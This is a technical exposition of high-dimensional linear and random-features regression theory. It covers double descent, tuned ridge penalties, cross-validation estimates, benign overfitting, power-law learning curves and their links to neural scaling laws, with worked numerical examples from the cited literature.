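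Dobriban and Wager show that λ = σ²γ/r² remains the best penalty for any Σ if the true weights are random and have no preferred direction. With this penalty, the test error including noise is σ²κ/λ. They also show that for γ < 1, the error of tuned ridge regression stays bounded as the signal strength r grows, and approaches that of least squares. At γ = 1 the error grows like r. For γ > 1 it grows like r², because no penalty can recover the directions that the training inputs miss.

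A model can also predict well but estimate the weights poorly. Dobriban and Wager find that at γ = 1, the product of the tuned model's test error (including noise) and the squared error of its weights is r²σ² for every Σ. Strongly correlated inputs make y easier to predict but the weights harder to estimate.

### The error for any covariance

For a general Σ, let s₁, …, s_d be its eigenvalues and w₁, …, w_d the components of w* along its eigenvectors. Two sums determine the error:

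B = κ² Σₖ sₖwₖ²/(sₖ + κ)² and D₂ = Σₖ sₖ²/(sₖ + κ)².

B is the bias in Nakkiran's sense, the error that remains after averaging over all training sets. The deterministic equivalent for RΣR turns the shrinkage part of the error into B/(1 − D₂/n). For the noise part, σ²(dκ/dλ − 1), differentiating the fixed-point equation gives dλ/dκ = 1 − D₂/n. Together,

excess test error ≈ B/(1 − D₂/n) + σ²(D₂/n)/(1 − D₂/n).

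Using the formula requires solving the fixed-point equation for κ at the chosen λ, then evaluating the two sums. When Σ = I and λ → 0, the solution above the threshold has κ = γ − 1 and D₂/n = 1/γ, which reproduces the branch for that regime. Below the threshold, κ tends to 0 and D₂ tends to d as λ → 0, so the error is σ²γ/(1 − γ) for every invertible Σ and every target. The covariance and target therefore affect the error of unregularised regression only when d exceeds n.

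Adding σ² to both sides gives a more compact form:

test error including noise ≈ (B + σ²)/(1 − D₂/n).

The part of the target that the model misses has the same effect as label noise, and sampling magnifies both by the same factor, so test error can peak even when the labels have no noise. Atanasov and colleagues give an example in which the data covariance has 10 eigenvalues of 1, 100 of 0.01 and 10,000 of 0.00001. While the model is learning one group, the signal in directions with smaller eigenvalues acts as noise, and the error can peak when the number of examples is near the number of eigenvalues in that group.

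Hastie and colleagues prove versions of the formula that use the actual eigenvalues at finite n and d. For ridge regression at a fixed positive penalty, their bound on the approximation error shrinks almost as fast as 1/√n. For minimum-norm regression, they prove a bound that shrinks only as n^(−1/7), but they expect the true rate to be 1/√n.

### Target alignment

Target alignment describes how much of w* lies along the leading eigenvectors of Σ. Suppose γ = 2, half the eigenvalues are 1.8, and the other half are 0.2. For minimum-norm regression, setting the effective dimension equal to n gives κ = 0.6. On average, the model recovers 75% of each weight in the strong directions and 25% in the weak ones.

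We scale the target so that predicting zero has an excess error of 1, and keep σ² = 0.25. If the target lies wholly in the strong directions, the excess error is 0.58, which is better than the 0.75 for identity covariance. If it lies wholly in the weak directions, the excess error is 1.92, almost twice that of predicting zero. Noise contributes 0.42 in both cases.

Whether a penalty helps also depends on alignment. In the aligned case, a small positive λ reduces the error only if σ² exceeds about 0.03. With less noise, the implicit penalty κ is already too large, and increasing it raises the error. In the misaligned case, a positive penalty helps even without noise because it reduces the variance from the random inputs. *On the Optimal Weighted ℓ₂ Regularization in Overparameterized Linear Regression* (Wu and Xu, 2020) proves general conditions for when a penalty helps.

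When κ is too large at λ = 0, the best penalty is negative. A negative λ cancels only part of the implicit penalty, so κ stays positive. For Σ = I, λ can go down to −(√γ − 1)², where it would cancel the smallest non-zero sample eigenvalue. Patil, Du and Tibshirani (2024) show in *Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction* that if test data come from the training distribution, the best penalty is always positive for γ < 1, but it can be negative for γ > 1 when the target is aligned and the noise is low enough. They also show that when the test distribution differs, a negative penalty can be best even with γ < 1, or with identity covariance in training.

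### When the best model has more parameters than examples

The examples so far fixed the total signal and included every coordinate that carried it. In practice, people usually add features in the hope of capturing something the model was missing. Hastie and colleagues represent this with a misspecified model, in which y depends on many independent coordinates but the regression uses only d of them. If the included coordinates carry a fraction q of the signal, the rest acts as extra noise, and the earlier formulas apply with r² replaced by qr² and σ² by σ² + (1 − q)r². The omitted signal also adds (1 − q)r² directly to the error, because no weights on the included coordinates can predict it.

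More features can now reduce the bias if q rises fast enough. Hastie and colleagues let the missing fraction fall as 1 − q = (1 + γ)^(−a). With r² = 1, σ² = 0.25 and a = 2, the lowest minimum-norm error is 0.93 below the threshold, at γ ≈ 0.2, and 0.84 above it, at γ ≈ 3. The best unregularised model therefore has about three times as many parameters as examples, but is not much better than predicting zero.

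Tuned ridge regression does much better on the same problem. Its error is about 0.66 at γ = 1, close to its minimum over all γ. Hastie and colleagues conclude that, in this model, someone who tunes the penalty should aim for a number of features near the interpolation threshold, where minimum-norm regression fails.

Large models have a greater advantage in their latent-space model. Each example has k hidden variables z, with k much smaller than d, and the target is y = θ·z + ξ, where ξ is label noise. The regression's inputs are d noisy measurements of z, x = Wz + u, where W is a fixed d-by-k matrix whose rows have length 1, and the entries of u are independent standard normals. The covariance of x, I + WWᵀ, has k large eigenvalues, which Hastie and colleagues set equal to 1 + d/k, and the coefficient vector that best predicts y from x lies in the span of the corresponding eigenvectors.

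In this model, the minimum-norm error falls steadily as γ increases above 1 and approaches its lowest value as γ goes to infinity. Each new coordinate is another measurement of the same k variables, so the measurement noise averages out. Simulations with k = 20, averaged over 100 runs, agree with the formula.

At large γ the best non-negative penalty is zero, even with noisy labels. Hastie and colleagues explain this with an old observation that noise in the inputs acts as a ridge penalty. When d is far larger than n, the measurement noise matrix U has UUᵀ/n close to γI, so the noise adds about γ to every eigenvalue of XXᵀ/n. The hidden variables enter XXᵀ/n with a factor of d/k, so minimum-norm regression on x behaves like ridge regression on z with a penalty of γ/(d/k) = k/n. The best penalty for regression on z is (k/n) var(ξ)/‖θ‖², which is smaller than k/n whenever the signal is stronger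 than the label noise. In one of their examples, ‖θ‖ = 1 and the label noise has standard deviation 0.1, so the implicit penalty is already 100 times the best value.

Neither model shows that interpolation is good in general. In the misspecified model, a positive penalty gives lower error than interpolation at every γ, and in the latent-space model, the measurement noise regularises the fit. Hastie and colleagues prove that, in the limit, minimum-norm regression is never the best ridge solution if the labels are noisy and the target has no special relation to the eigenvectors of Σ.

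### Estimating test error from the training set

These formulas for the best λ require r², σ² and often Σ, which are unknown in practice. Generalised cross-validation avoids the problem by estimating the test error from the training error.

It uses the relation that came from deleting one training example at a time:

training error ≈ (λ/κ)² × (excess test error + σ²).

The training inputs determine λ/κ, which is close to 1 − tr[Σ̂R]/n. Dividing the training error by the square of this factor gives

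GCV(λ) = training error / (1 − tr[Σ̂R]/n)².

At γ = 1 with the best penalty of 0.25, the test error including noise is 0.64 and the training error is 0.098. Generalised cross-validation estimates the test error by multiplying the training error by about 6.6.

The estimate works even for a model that fits its training data perfectly. As λ goes to zero with d > n, the numerator and denominator both vanish, but their ratio tends to

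GCV(0) = (1/n) yᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻²y / [(1/n) tr (XXᵀ)⁻¹]².

Hastie and colleagues give a similar shortcut for leave-one-out cross-validation that uses each example's own diagonal entry of (XXᵀ)⁻¹ instead of the average. It gives the exact leave-one-out error without training n separate models.

To choose λ by GCV, the estimate must be accurate over the whole range of penalties at once, not just at each fixed λ, or its minimum could be in the wrong place. Hastie and colleagues prove this uniform accuracy for identity covariance and a range of penalties that excludes zero, and conclude that a penalty chosen by GCV or leave-one-out cross-validation performs as well in the limit as the best one. *Uniform Consistency of Generalized Cross-Validation for Ridge Regression* (2026) treats misspecified models and includes λ = 0. Stark and Dörnemann consider the test error for a particular training set and its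 label noise, instead of the average over noise.

Han and Xu (2026), in *The Distribution of Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolators*, find that for most targets, the penalty λ that minimises test error also nearly minimises the error of the weights and the error at the training inputs. A penalty tuned by GCV or k-fold cross-validation is therefore close to the best for all three. But strongly aligned targets, such as those in the latent-space model, can have a different best penalty.

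### When more samples hurt

Double descent is usually plotted for a growing model and a fixed dataset. The same formula applies when d is fixed and n grows, where it predicts that extra data can make the model worse. With r² = 1, σ² = 0.25 and d = 1000, minimum-norm regression has an excess error of 0.75 at n = 500. The error rises to 2.35 at n = 900 and does not return to 0.75 until n is about 1333.

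The error starts to rise at n = d(1 − σ/r) and peaks at n = d. Less label noise narrows the range where more data increases the error but does not remove it. Nakkiran simulated d = 1000 with r = 1 and σ = 0.1, where the formula predicts that the rise starts at n = 900, and found close agreement between theory and experiment. If σ is at least as large as r, every additional example up to n = d increases the expected error, and it is best to predict zero.

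The harm comes from how a new example changes the weights. Let x⊥ be the part of the new input x that lies outside the span of the earlier ones. To fit the new label while keeping the old fits, minimum-norm regression moves the weights by

x⊥ (y − x·ŵ)/‖x⊥‖².

The squared length of x⊥ is about d − n. At n = 500 this is 500, and the step is small. At n = 990 it is 10, so the new input has only a small component along x⊥, and the weights must change a lot in that direction to fit the label. This amplifies any noise in the label. Beyond n = d there are no new directions to fit, and further examples average the noise out.

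Actual errors vary around these expected values, so a rise in error between two sample sizes could be due to chance. *Provable More Data Hurt in High Dimensional Least Squares Estimator* (2020) derives central limit theorems for the error, and under certain assumptions the resulting confidence intervals confirm that the rise is real.

For Gaussian data with identity covariance, Nakkiran and colleagues prove that the expected error of optimally tuned ridge regression never increases with n, whatever the dimension d, target or noise level. In their proof, the error at the best penalty is a sum of terms σ²/(nℓ + dσ²/r²), where the values nℓ are the eigenvalues of XᵀX. Adding an example to X never lowers these eigenvalues, so no term increases. The best penalty satisfies nλ = dσ²/r² for every n, so someone who has tuned λ at one sample size can keep nλ fixed as more data arrive. Any larger fixed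 nλ gives a higher error, but that error also never increases with n.

For other covariances, the best nλ changes with n. Nakkiran and colleagues simulated regression in d = 30 dimensions, with fifteen covariance eigenvalues equal to 10, fifteen equal to 1, and a target almost entirely in the directions with eigenvalue 1. As n grew, the error of unregularised regression peaked near n = 15 and again at n = 30, while the error with a tuned penalty fell throughout. They conjectured that the tuned error falls with n for every Gaussian covariance at finite n. Patil and colleagues proved the corresponding result in the proportional limit, that the tuned error never decreases as γ grows. They also showed that a poorly chosen penalty can make the error non-monotone again.

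The guarantee fails for some data. Nakkiran and colleagues construct a two-dimensional example in which 98% of inputs are (1, 0) with label 1, and the other 2% are (0, 1) with label +20 or −20 at random. The best linear predictor is just the first coordinate. Only inputs along the second coordinate have noisy labels, but a single λ penalizes both coefficients. Going from one training sample to two raises the optimally tuned error from below 8.157 to above 8.179. The increase is tiny, but it shows that tuning the penalty does not guarantee that more data will help when the noise depends on the input.

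## Does the ratio of samples to dimension have to stay fixed?

For ridge regression, the ratio does not have to stay fixed. The error formula also holds when n grows and the data distribution stays the same, even if the distribution has infinitely many dimensions, provided the total variance in the weaker directions is not too large. The error can then fall towards zero, and the formula gives the rate.

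### One dataset has one dimension

In the proportional limit, the input dimension grows with the number of samples, but in practice people choose the inputs once and then collect more or fewer examples. Cheng and Montanari (2024), in *Dimension free ridge regression*, consider a problem with n = 1000 samples and dimension d = 50. The dimension could be treated as a constant, a fixed fraction of n, or something closer to n^(2/3), and each choice calls for a different limit. They argue that these distinctions come from the technical tools, not from the statistics of the problem.

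The usual assumptions about Σ also fit many real datasets poorly. Bach (2023), in *High-dimensional analysis of double descent for linear regression with random projections*, makes the typical assumptions that d/n tends to a constant, the distribution of the eigenvalues of Σ converges, and all of them stay between two positive constants. Many real covariances instead follow a power law, with the ith largest eigenvalue proportional to i^(−a). *Power-Law Spectrum of the Random Feature Model* (2026) lists natural images, language-model representations and the intermediate features of neural networks as examples. With a = 1.5 and d = 10,000, the largest eigenvalue is a million times the smallest, and the ratio grows without limit as d increases. Bach notes that power laws violate his assumptions, but his formulas still matched simulations.

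### What replaces the dimension

The ridge formula for a general Σ depends on d only through sums over the eigenvalues sₖ of Σ, such as the effective dimension D = Σₖ sₖ/(sₖ + κ) and D₂, the sum of the squares of the same terms. Both can be finite when d is infinite, so the formula itself does not require d/n to be constant. The hard part was proving that the formula is accurate.

Cheng and Montanari prove it for inputs with any number of coordinates, as long as their total variance is finite. In place of d, their bounds contain a number d_Σ, at least as large as n, that satisfies

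sₖ + sₖ₊₁ + sₖ₊₂ + … ≤ d_Σ sₖ for every k up to n.

For identity covariance with d > n, d_Σ equals d. For eigenvalues i^(−1.5), the left side is about 2k times sₖ, so d_Σ is about 2n even though d is infinite.

They also assume that x = Σ^(1/2) z, where the coordinates of z are either independent with light tails or dependent but subject to a concentration condition. Either assumption keeps the quadratic forms in the leave-one-out argument close to their means. d_Σ also must not be too large. When λ is comparable to κ and the eigenvalues fall no faster than a power law, the noise part of the formula is accurate for d_Σ up to about n^1.3, and the shrinkage part up to about n^1.16. With identity covariance, d may therefore exceed n, but the theorem does not cover d = n².

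The bounds are multiplicative, meaning the true error lies within a factor of 1 ± Δ of the prediction, for some small Δ. Earlier bounds were additive. Suppose the formula predicts an excess error of 0.0003 at n = 10,000. An additive bound of 1/√n = 0.01 would allow the true error to be zero or thirty times the prediction, so it would be too loose to establish how fast the error falls. A multiplicative bound of 1% would put the error between 0.000297 and 0.000303.

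In the proportional regime with a fixed positive penalty, Δ shrinks almost as fast as the additive errors in Stark and Dörnemann's bounds. The guarantees for minimum-norm regression are much weaker. Above the interpolation threshold, Δ for the shrinkage part is of order n^(−1/28), which is still 0.78 at n = 1000. Cheng and Montanari do not expect this exponent to be tight. In their simulations with power-law spectra, the formula was accurate well beyond what they could prove.

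They also describe a simpler problem with the same predicted error. Someone measures each √sₖ wₖ directly, with independent noise of variance ω²/n, and shrinks the measurements with penalty κ. Here ω² = σ² + E, where E is the excess error itself. The error is E = B + ω²D₂/n, where B is the bias from the general ridge formula. Solving for E gives that formula again.

### Fitting noise harmlessly

A model shows benign overfitting if it fits noisy labels exactly and its excess test error still tends to zero. In 2020, Peter Bartlett and colleagues gave conditions for this in terms of the eigenvalues of Σ. Their bounds left the constants unspecified, and Cheng and Montanari's formula gives them in several cases.

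Minimum-norm regression with d > n has D = n, but the noise adds σ²(D₂/n)/(1 − D₂/n) to the test error, which depends on D₂. Overfitting the noise therefore adds little to the test error when D₂ is much smaller than n. This happens when D is a sum of many small terms, because D₂ sums the squares of those terms, and squaring shrinks small terms by the largest factor.

Suppose n = 1000, and Σ has 10 eigenvalues of 1 and 100,000 eigenvalues of 0.0001. Setting D = n gives κ ≈ 0.01. Each strong direction adds 0.99 to D, so the model recovers 99% of any weight there. Each weak direction adds about 0.01, but together they add 990. The squares of all these contributions sum to 19.6, so the excess error from noise is 0.02σ². The model fits all 1000 noisy labels by spreading the noise over the weak directions, and a new input varies too little in any of them for the noise to affect its prediction much.

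Power-law eigenvalues with a > 1 fall too quickly for benign overfitting. As n grows, D₂/n tends to 1 − 1/a, and the error that noise adds to minimum-norm regression tends to (a − 1)σ², which is half the noise variance when a = 1.5. Cheng and Montanari find benign overfitting at the boundary, with eigenvalues such as 1/(i(1 + log i)²), but the error from noise falls only as σ²/log n, so halving it requires squaring the number of examples. When a < 1, the total variance grows with d, so d must be finite. Atanasov and colleagues show that D₂/n then falls as a power of n/d, and overfitting becomes harmless when d is far larger than n.

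### A learning curve for power-law data

Let the eigenvalues be sᵢ = i^(−a) with a > 1, and let the target have power sᵢwᵢ² = i^(−b) in direction i, with b > 1. For minimum-norm regression, the equation for κ is

n = Σᵢ 1/(1 + κi^a).

The terms are close to 1 when i is well below κ^(−1/a) and close to 0 when i is well above it. The sum is therefore proportional to κ^(−1/a), and κ falls as n^(−a). Replacing the sum by an integral gives the constant: κ ≈ (c/n)^a, with c = (π/a)/sin(π/a). For a = 1.5, c is about 2.42, and the model recovers half of the true weight in direction i ≈ 0.41n.

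Without label noise, the error is B/(1 − D₂/n). The denominator tends to 1/a, so the rate comes from

B = Σᵢ i^(−b) [κi^a/(1 + κi^a)]².

The bracket is the fraction of weight i that the model misses. For i well above n, this fraction is close to 1, and these directions together contribute about n^(−(b−1)) to the error. For i well below n, the fraction is about κi^a, so direction i contributes about κ²i^(2a−b). If b − 1 is less than 2a, directions near i = n dominate the sum of these contributions, which is also of order n^(−(b−1)). If b − 1 is greater than 2a, the first few directions dominate and contribute about κ², or n^(−2a). The error therefore falls as n to the power −min(b − 1, 2a), as Atanasov and colleagues also derive. Concentrating more of the target's power in the leading directions stops improving this rate once b − 1 exceeds 2a, because the model still shrinks even the largest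 weights slightly.

For a = 1.5 and b = 2, the exponent is min(1, 3) = 1 and the error is about 2.9/n, so four times as much data cuts the error to a quarter. The table also shows the effect of label noise with variance 0.01.

| n | κ when λ → 0 | Minimum-norm error, no noise | Minimum-norm error, σ² = 0.01 | Error at best λ, σ² = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.00047 | 0.0073 | 0.0123 | 0.0119 |
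| 1600 | 0.000059 | 0.0018 | 0.0068 | 0.0049 |
| 6400 | 0.0000073 | 0.00046 | 0.0055 | 0.0022 |
| 25,600 | 0.00000092 | 0.00011 | 0.0051 | 0.0011 |

With noise, the minimum-norm error levels off at 0.005, which is (a − 1)σ². A tuned penalty, which here shrinks as n^(−0.75), keeps the error falling, but the rate approaches n^(−1/2), at which four times the data halves the error. In general, if the noiseless exponent is m, the exponent with noise and the best penalty is m/(m + 1). A penalty that stays fixed as n grows eventually stops the improvement even without noise, because more data barely change κ once it has fallen to about λ.

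Cheng and Montanari's bound for the shrinkage part does not cover this example because it requires the sum of wᵢ²/sᵢ to be finite, which here means b > 2a + 1. They think this condition is an artefact of the proof. Defilippis, Loureiro and Misiakiewicz (2024), in *Dimension-free deterministic equivalents and scaling laws for random feature regression*, prove a multiplicative bound without this condition for a model that becomes ridge regression as its number of features grows. Their bound applies to penalties as small as n^(−a−1/12), which are already too small to affect the exponent.

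### Why a limited number of features makes the error level off

Suppose the model first compresses each input into p random linear combinations of its coordinates and then trains one weight for each. It can now run out of features as well as data. Defilippis and colleagues show that with unlimited data the error tends to

Σᵢ i^(−b) κ/(i^(−a) + κ), where κ is now the value at which D = p.

This floor falls as p to the power −min(b − 1, a). For a = 1.5 and b = 2 it is about 5.8/p, so a model with 1000 features cannot get its error below 0.0058. Minimum-norm regression on the full input reaches the same error with 500 examples.

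The smaller of n and p thus sets the power law. In the noiseless case with λ → 0 and n > p, Atanasov and colleagues find that the error equals the floor divided by 1 − p/n. The error diverges as n approaches p, the interpolation threshold, and is within 10% of the floor by n = 11p. Far beyond the threshold, the gap between the error and the floor shrinks as 1/n for any a and b.

If b − 1 is greater than a, the random choice of a limited number of features can also become the main source of error long before n reaches p. For a = 1.5 and b = 3.5, this happens at n of order √p according to Atanasov and colleagues' formula, or roughly 100 examples for a model with 10,000 features. Averaging several models with different random features removes this part of the error.

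Label noise reduces the number of features worth using. For a = 1.5 and b = 2, the results of Defilippis and colleagues imply that about √n features are enough to reach the best rate, n^(−1/2). With 10,000 noisy examples, using far more than a few hundred features would not improve the rate.

### From linear models to the scaling laws of large networks

Jared Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020 that the test loss of language models falls as a power law in the number of parameters and in the amount of training text. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues later fitted the loss as a constant plus a power-law term for each. The linear model reproduces this shape, including how the loss stops falling when either data or parameters are too scarce. It also links the exponents to the spectrum of the data and the alignment of the target.

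The model takes a and b as inputs, so it does not predict the measured exponents from first principles. According to Atanasov and colleagues, Kaplan's exponents for text were below 0.1. Matching them would require b close to 1, which means the target's power is spread over very many weak directions. The comparison is also loose because language models minimise a different loss and learn their own features.

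The linear model does better at predicting how to divide a computing budget between n and p. If error falls with the same exponent in n and p, and training cost is proportional to their product, both should grow in proportion to the square root of the budget. This is close to the "Chinchilla" rule that Hoffmann and colleagues found for language models. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) credits earlier work by Elliot Paquette and colleagues with showing that the linear model follows the Chinchilla rule over a large range of its exponents.

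Recent results extend the theory beyond linear models. *Power-Law Spectrum of the Random Feature Model* shows that after a random layer with a nonlinearity, the features have the same power-law exponent as the inputs. Wortsman and Loureiro (2025), in *Kernel ridge regression under power-law data*, study kernel methods, which fit nonlinear functions using a measure of similarity between inputs. For a > 1, they prove that the eigenvalues of polynomial kernels fall with the same exponent as those of the data, up to logarithmic factors. For a < 1, they find that the number of examples one family of kernels needs depends on tr Σ/s₁, a simpler measure of effective dimension, instead of d. With d = 1000 and a = 0.5, this measure is about 62.

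All these results assume light-tailed inputs, which excludes features that are usually absent but matter when they appear, such as a rare medical term. *Asymmetric Scaling Laws from Sparse Features* (Sous and Winer, 2026) models data with such features. Coordinate j is non-zero with probability j^(−c) and is scaled to have variance j^(−a). The target weights are random, which makes b equal to a. Gaussian data with the same covariance would give an exponent of a − 1 for both samples and features. For c > 1, Sous and Winer prove that the exponent for features is still a − 1, but the exponent for samples drops to (a − 1)/c.

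A model cannot learn the weight of a coordinate that is zero in every training example. With c = 2, only about 177 coordinates are ever non-zero in a training set of 10,000 examples. In the main example, where a = 3.3 and c = 2, quadrupling the data reduces the error by a factor of about 5, compared with 24 for Gaussian data. A fixed computing budget should then go mostly to data, with n growing as the square of p.

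Sous and Winer also trained the output layer of a two-layer network with a fixed random first layer and a ReLU nonlinearity, which sets negative values to zero. The fitted exponent was about 1.5 in three of their four experiments and about 1.2 in the fourth, which used sparse data and varied the sample count. The gap was smaller than the linear theory predicts but in the same direction. Their theory does not yet include label noise, a ridge penalty or learned features, and they have not tested it on deep networks or language models.

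## What can random features and kernels learn when samples and dimension are comparable?

Every model so far has been linear in its inputs. A random features model can represent nonlinear functions, yet when n is proportional to d it learns only the linear part of its target. The model is a two-layer network with a random, fixed first layer:

f(x) = a₁φ(u₁·x) + … + a_pφ(u_p·x).

The u_j are p independent random directions of length 1, and φ is a nonlinear activation function such as ReLU, φ(z) = max(z, 0). Training adjusts only the output weights a, so it is still ridge regression, with the p numbers φ(u_j·x) in place of the d inputs. Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht introduced the model in 2007 as an approximation to kernel methods that takes less computation. As p grows with n and d fixed, the model becomes kernel ridge regression, where the similarity K(x, x′) of two inputs is the average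 of φ(u·x)φ(u·x′) over random directions u.

In linear regression, d sets both the number of parameters and the difficulty of the problem. Random features separate the two, because the number of features p can change while the data stay the same. In the limit considered here, n, d and p go to infinity together, with n/d and p/d fixed.

### Each feature as a linear part plus noise

For Gaussian inputs with identity covariance, z = u_j·x is a standard normal number. The Hermite polynomials are a convenient basis for functions of such a number. The first four are 1, z, z² − 1 and z³ − 3z. The product of any two different ones has mean zero, and the square of the kth, He_k, has mean k!. The activation can therefore be expanded as

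φ(z) = c₀ + c₁z + c₂(z² − 1)/√2 + c₃(z³ − 3z)/√6 + …, with c_k = E[φ(z) He_k(z)]/√(k!),

and the squares of the coefficients add up to E[φ(z)²].

For ReLU, c₀ = 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.40 and c₁ = 0.50. Since E[φ(z)²] = 0.5, all the higher terms together have variance 0.5 − 0.159 − 0.25 ≈ 0.091, or a standard deviation c⋆ of about 0.30. In the proportional limit, each feature then behaves like

0.40 + 0.50 (u_j·x) + 0.30 g_j,

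where g_j is an independent standard normal number, drawn afresh for every feature and every example.

The higher terms are fixed functions of x, but they act as noise because they add variance to each feature and almost no covariance between features, while independent noise would add none. The covariance between two features is c₁²t + c₂²t² + c₃²t³ + …, where t = u_j·u_l is the cosine of the angle between their directions. Random directions in high dimension are nearly perpendicular, with t of order 1/√d. Over all p² pairs, the squares of the linear terms add up to order p²/d, which is proportional to p and therefore enough to move a typical eigenvalue of the feature covariance by a fixed amount. The squares of the quadratic terms add up to order p²/d², which stays bounded and has a negligible effect on a typical eigenvalue. On the diagonal, where t = 1, the higher terms still contribute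 their full variance c⋆².

Mei and Montanari (2019), in *The generalization error of random features regression*, proved that ridge regression has the same limiting test error on the Gaussian replacement as on the true features, which matching covariances alone does not prove. The replacement is an instance of the latent-space model from linear regression, with the d inputs as hidden variables and the p features as noisy measurements of them. Liao and Mahoney call it a linear equivalent and define the term relative to a chosen scalar output, such as test error, because the feature matrices remain different.

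In *Generalisation error in learning with random features and the hidden manifold model*, Gerace, Loureiro and colleagues (2020) used the replica method to extend the replacement to other convex losses and to structured first layers. Their formula is not rigorous, but it matched simulations at d = 200. It also accounts for an earlier observation that perpendicular first-layer directions give lower error than independent ones.

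A finite p matters even if the features are meant only to approximate a kernel. Liao, Couillet and Mahoney (2020), in *A random matrix analysis of random Fourier features*, studied features that take both the cosine and the sine of each random projection. The matrix of inner products between training examples converges entry by entry to the Gaussian kernel matrix, but not in operator norm when n, d and p are comparable. The sample covariance fails in the same way. On MNIST images of threes and sevens, with n = 1000 and d = 784, the training errors followed their finite-p formula and departed from the kernel's prediction.

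### Double descent in the number of features

Suppose y = w*·x + ε, with signal strength r² = ‖w*‖² and noise variance σ². Let A be the error that a limited number of features leaves even with unlimited data. It depends on the activation and on p/d, and for ReLU it falls from 0.31r² at p/d = 1.5 to 0.14r² at p/d = 3. For p < n and no penalty, Mei and Montanari's formula reduces to

excess test error = (A + σ²p/n)/(1 − p/n).

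Since A is still positive at p = n, the error diverges there even if the labels have no noise, unlike in linear regression on inputs with identity covariance.

The table gives the exact errors for ReLU with n/d = 3, r² = 1 and λ → 0.

| p/n | Excess test error, σ² = 0 | Excess test error, σ² = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| 0.3 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 1.63 | 3.88 |
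| 1 | diverges | diverges |
| 1.1 | 1.48 | 4.06 |
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.044 | 0.15 |
| p ≫ n | 0.028 | 0.11 |

With noisy labels, the error follows the usual U-shaped curve below the threshold, with a minimum near p = 0.3n. Far past the threshold, the error is about seven times lower than that minimum. Mei and Montanari prove that for p > n, adding features always reduces both the error from label noise and the error that would remain without it. Their simulations of the noiseless case, averaged over 20 runs, agree closely with the formula.

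The limit of very large p has a simple interpretation. Apart from a constant, the kernel matrix of the training inputs behaves like c₁²XXᵀ/d + c⋆²I, and the second term acts as a ridge penalty. An unpenalised model with p far above n is therefore equivalent to ridge regression on the raw inputs with penalty

λ = γc⋆²/c₁²,

which is about 0.36γ for ReLU. Mei and Montanari call this self-induced regularisation. In the noisy example it gives an error of 0.108. Optimally tuned ridge regression on the raw inputs achieves 0.106, which random features cannot beat on this problem. The very large network does well here because it has become a good linear model.

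This equivalence also settles when an explicit penalty helps. The best penalty on the raw inputs is γσ²/r², and the features already supply γc⋆²/c₁². If r²/σ² exceeds c₁²/c⋆², about 2.75 for ReLU, the built-in penalty is already too large and the best explicit penalty is zero. With more noise, adding a penalty lowers the error. (Mei and Montanari's formal proposition prints this condition the wrong way round, but their discussion and plots have it right.)

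Without a penalty, the error is not always lowest far past the threshold. At n/d = 3, the error for very large p is 0.028r² + 0.32σ², so predicting zero is better once σ² exceeds about 3r². At n/d = 10, the noise coefficient drops to 0.10, so the large model can tolerate much more noise. Mei and Montanari find that with the best penalty at each p, the peak disappears and the error falls steadily as p grows.

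Regularisation may also explain why practitioners seldom see the peak. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) shows double descent in ResNet-18, an image-recognition network. But *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) points out that double descent is generally absent from scaling studies of language models and vision transformers, possibly because early stopping and stochastic gradient descent suppress it.

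### Which randomness causes which peak

The training inputs, the label noise and the first layer are all random in this model. Earlier papers disagreed about which of them produces the peak at p = n. The order in which they averaged over these sources determined whether they attributed the same diverging variance term to the first layer or to the sample.

Adlam and Pennington (2020), in *Understanding Double Descent Requires a Fine-Grained Bias-Variance Decomposition*, removed the ambiguity by assigning a separate share of the variance to each source and to each combination of sources. Two shares diverge at p = n. One belongs to the combination of the inputs and the first layer, and the other to the combination of those two with label noise. At p = n the feature matrix is square and nearly singular. The combination of features it barely covers depends on both the inputs and the first layer,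 so redrawing either changes the error. Averaging the predictions over many first layers, or over many training sets, therefore removes the peak.

In this decomposition, the bias falls steadily with p and stays finite at the threshold. Mei and Montanari report a bias that diverges there because they average only over label noise.

A second peak in test error can appear as the number of samples n grows with p fixed. d'Ascoli, Sagun and Biroli (2020), in *Triple descent and the Two Kinds of Overfitting*, found peaks at both n = d and n = p in random features models with very noisy labels. In one of their examples, p = 10d, the activation is tanh (a smooth curve that levels off at −1 and 1), and the noise variance is five times the signal variance. The peak at n = d comes from label noise alone. Averaging ten models with different first layers shrinks the peak at n = p but hardly changes the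 one at n = d.

The self-induced penalty explains why the peak at n = d depends so much on the activation. For p far above n, the model is ridge regression on the raw inputs, and a weak penalty leaves some of linear regression's peak at γ = 1. Tanh is nearly linear for typical inputs, so its penalty is only about 0.07γ. Noise then contributes 0.64σ² to the test error at n = d/2, 1.38σ² at n = d and 0.77σ² at n = 2d. With ReLU the peak almost disappears, and noise contributes 0.27σ², 0.44σ² and 0.42σ² at the same sample counts.

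d'Ascoli and colleagues saw the same two peaks in three-layer networks with all weights trained, on Gaussian inputs with d = 196. The peak at n = d formed early in training. The other formed late, because it comes from very small eigenvalues and gradient descent is slow to fit the corresponding directions.

### Why the model learns only the linear part

The target may also contain a nonlinear part with variance F² that is uncorrelated with every linear function of the inputs. Mei and Montanari show that this part changes the test error in only two ways. The noise variance σ² becomes σ² + F², and F² is added to the error because the model predicts none of the nonlinear part.

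The theorem assumes that the nonlinear part is a random function with no preferred direction, but simulations suggest that the result also holds for fixed functions. The simulations used n = 300 and d = 100 and compared three targets: x₁ plus label noise of variance 0.5, x₁ + (x₁² − 1)/2 without noise, and x₁ + x₁x₂/√2 without noise. Each has a linear part of variance 1 and an additional variance of 0.5 from noise or nonlinearity. The three error curves nearly coincided over the whole range of p.

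The limit comes from the number of coefficients to estimate. A linear function of 100 inputs has 100 coefficients, while the quadratic terms have 5050 and the cubic terms 171,700. In general, a function of d inputs has about d^k/k! coefficients of degree k. With 300 examples, a model can estimate the linear coefficients fairly well but has far too little data to estimate all the quadratic ones.

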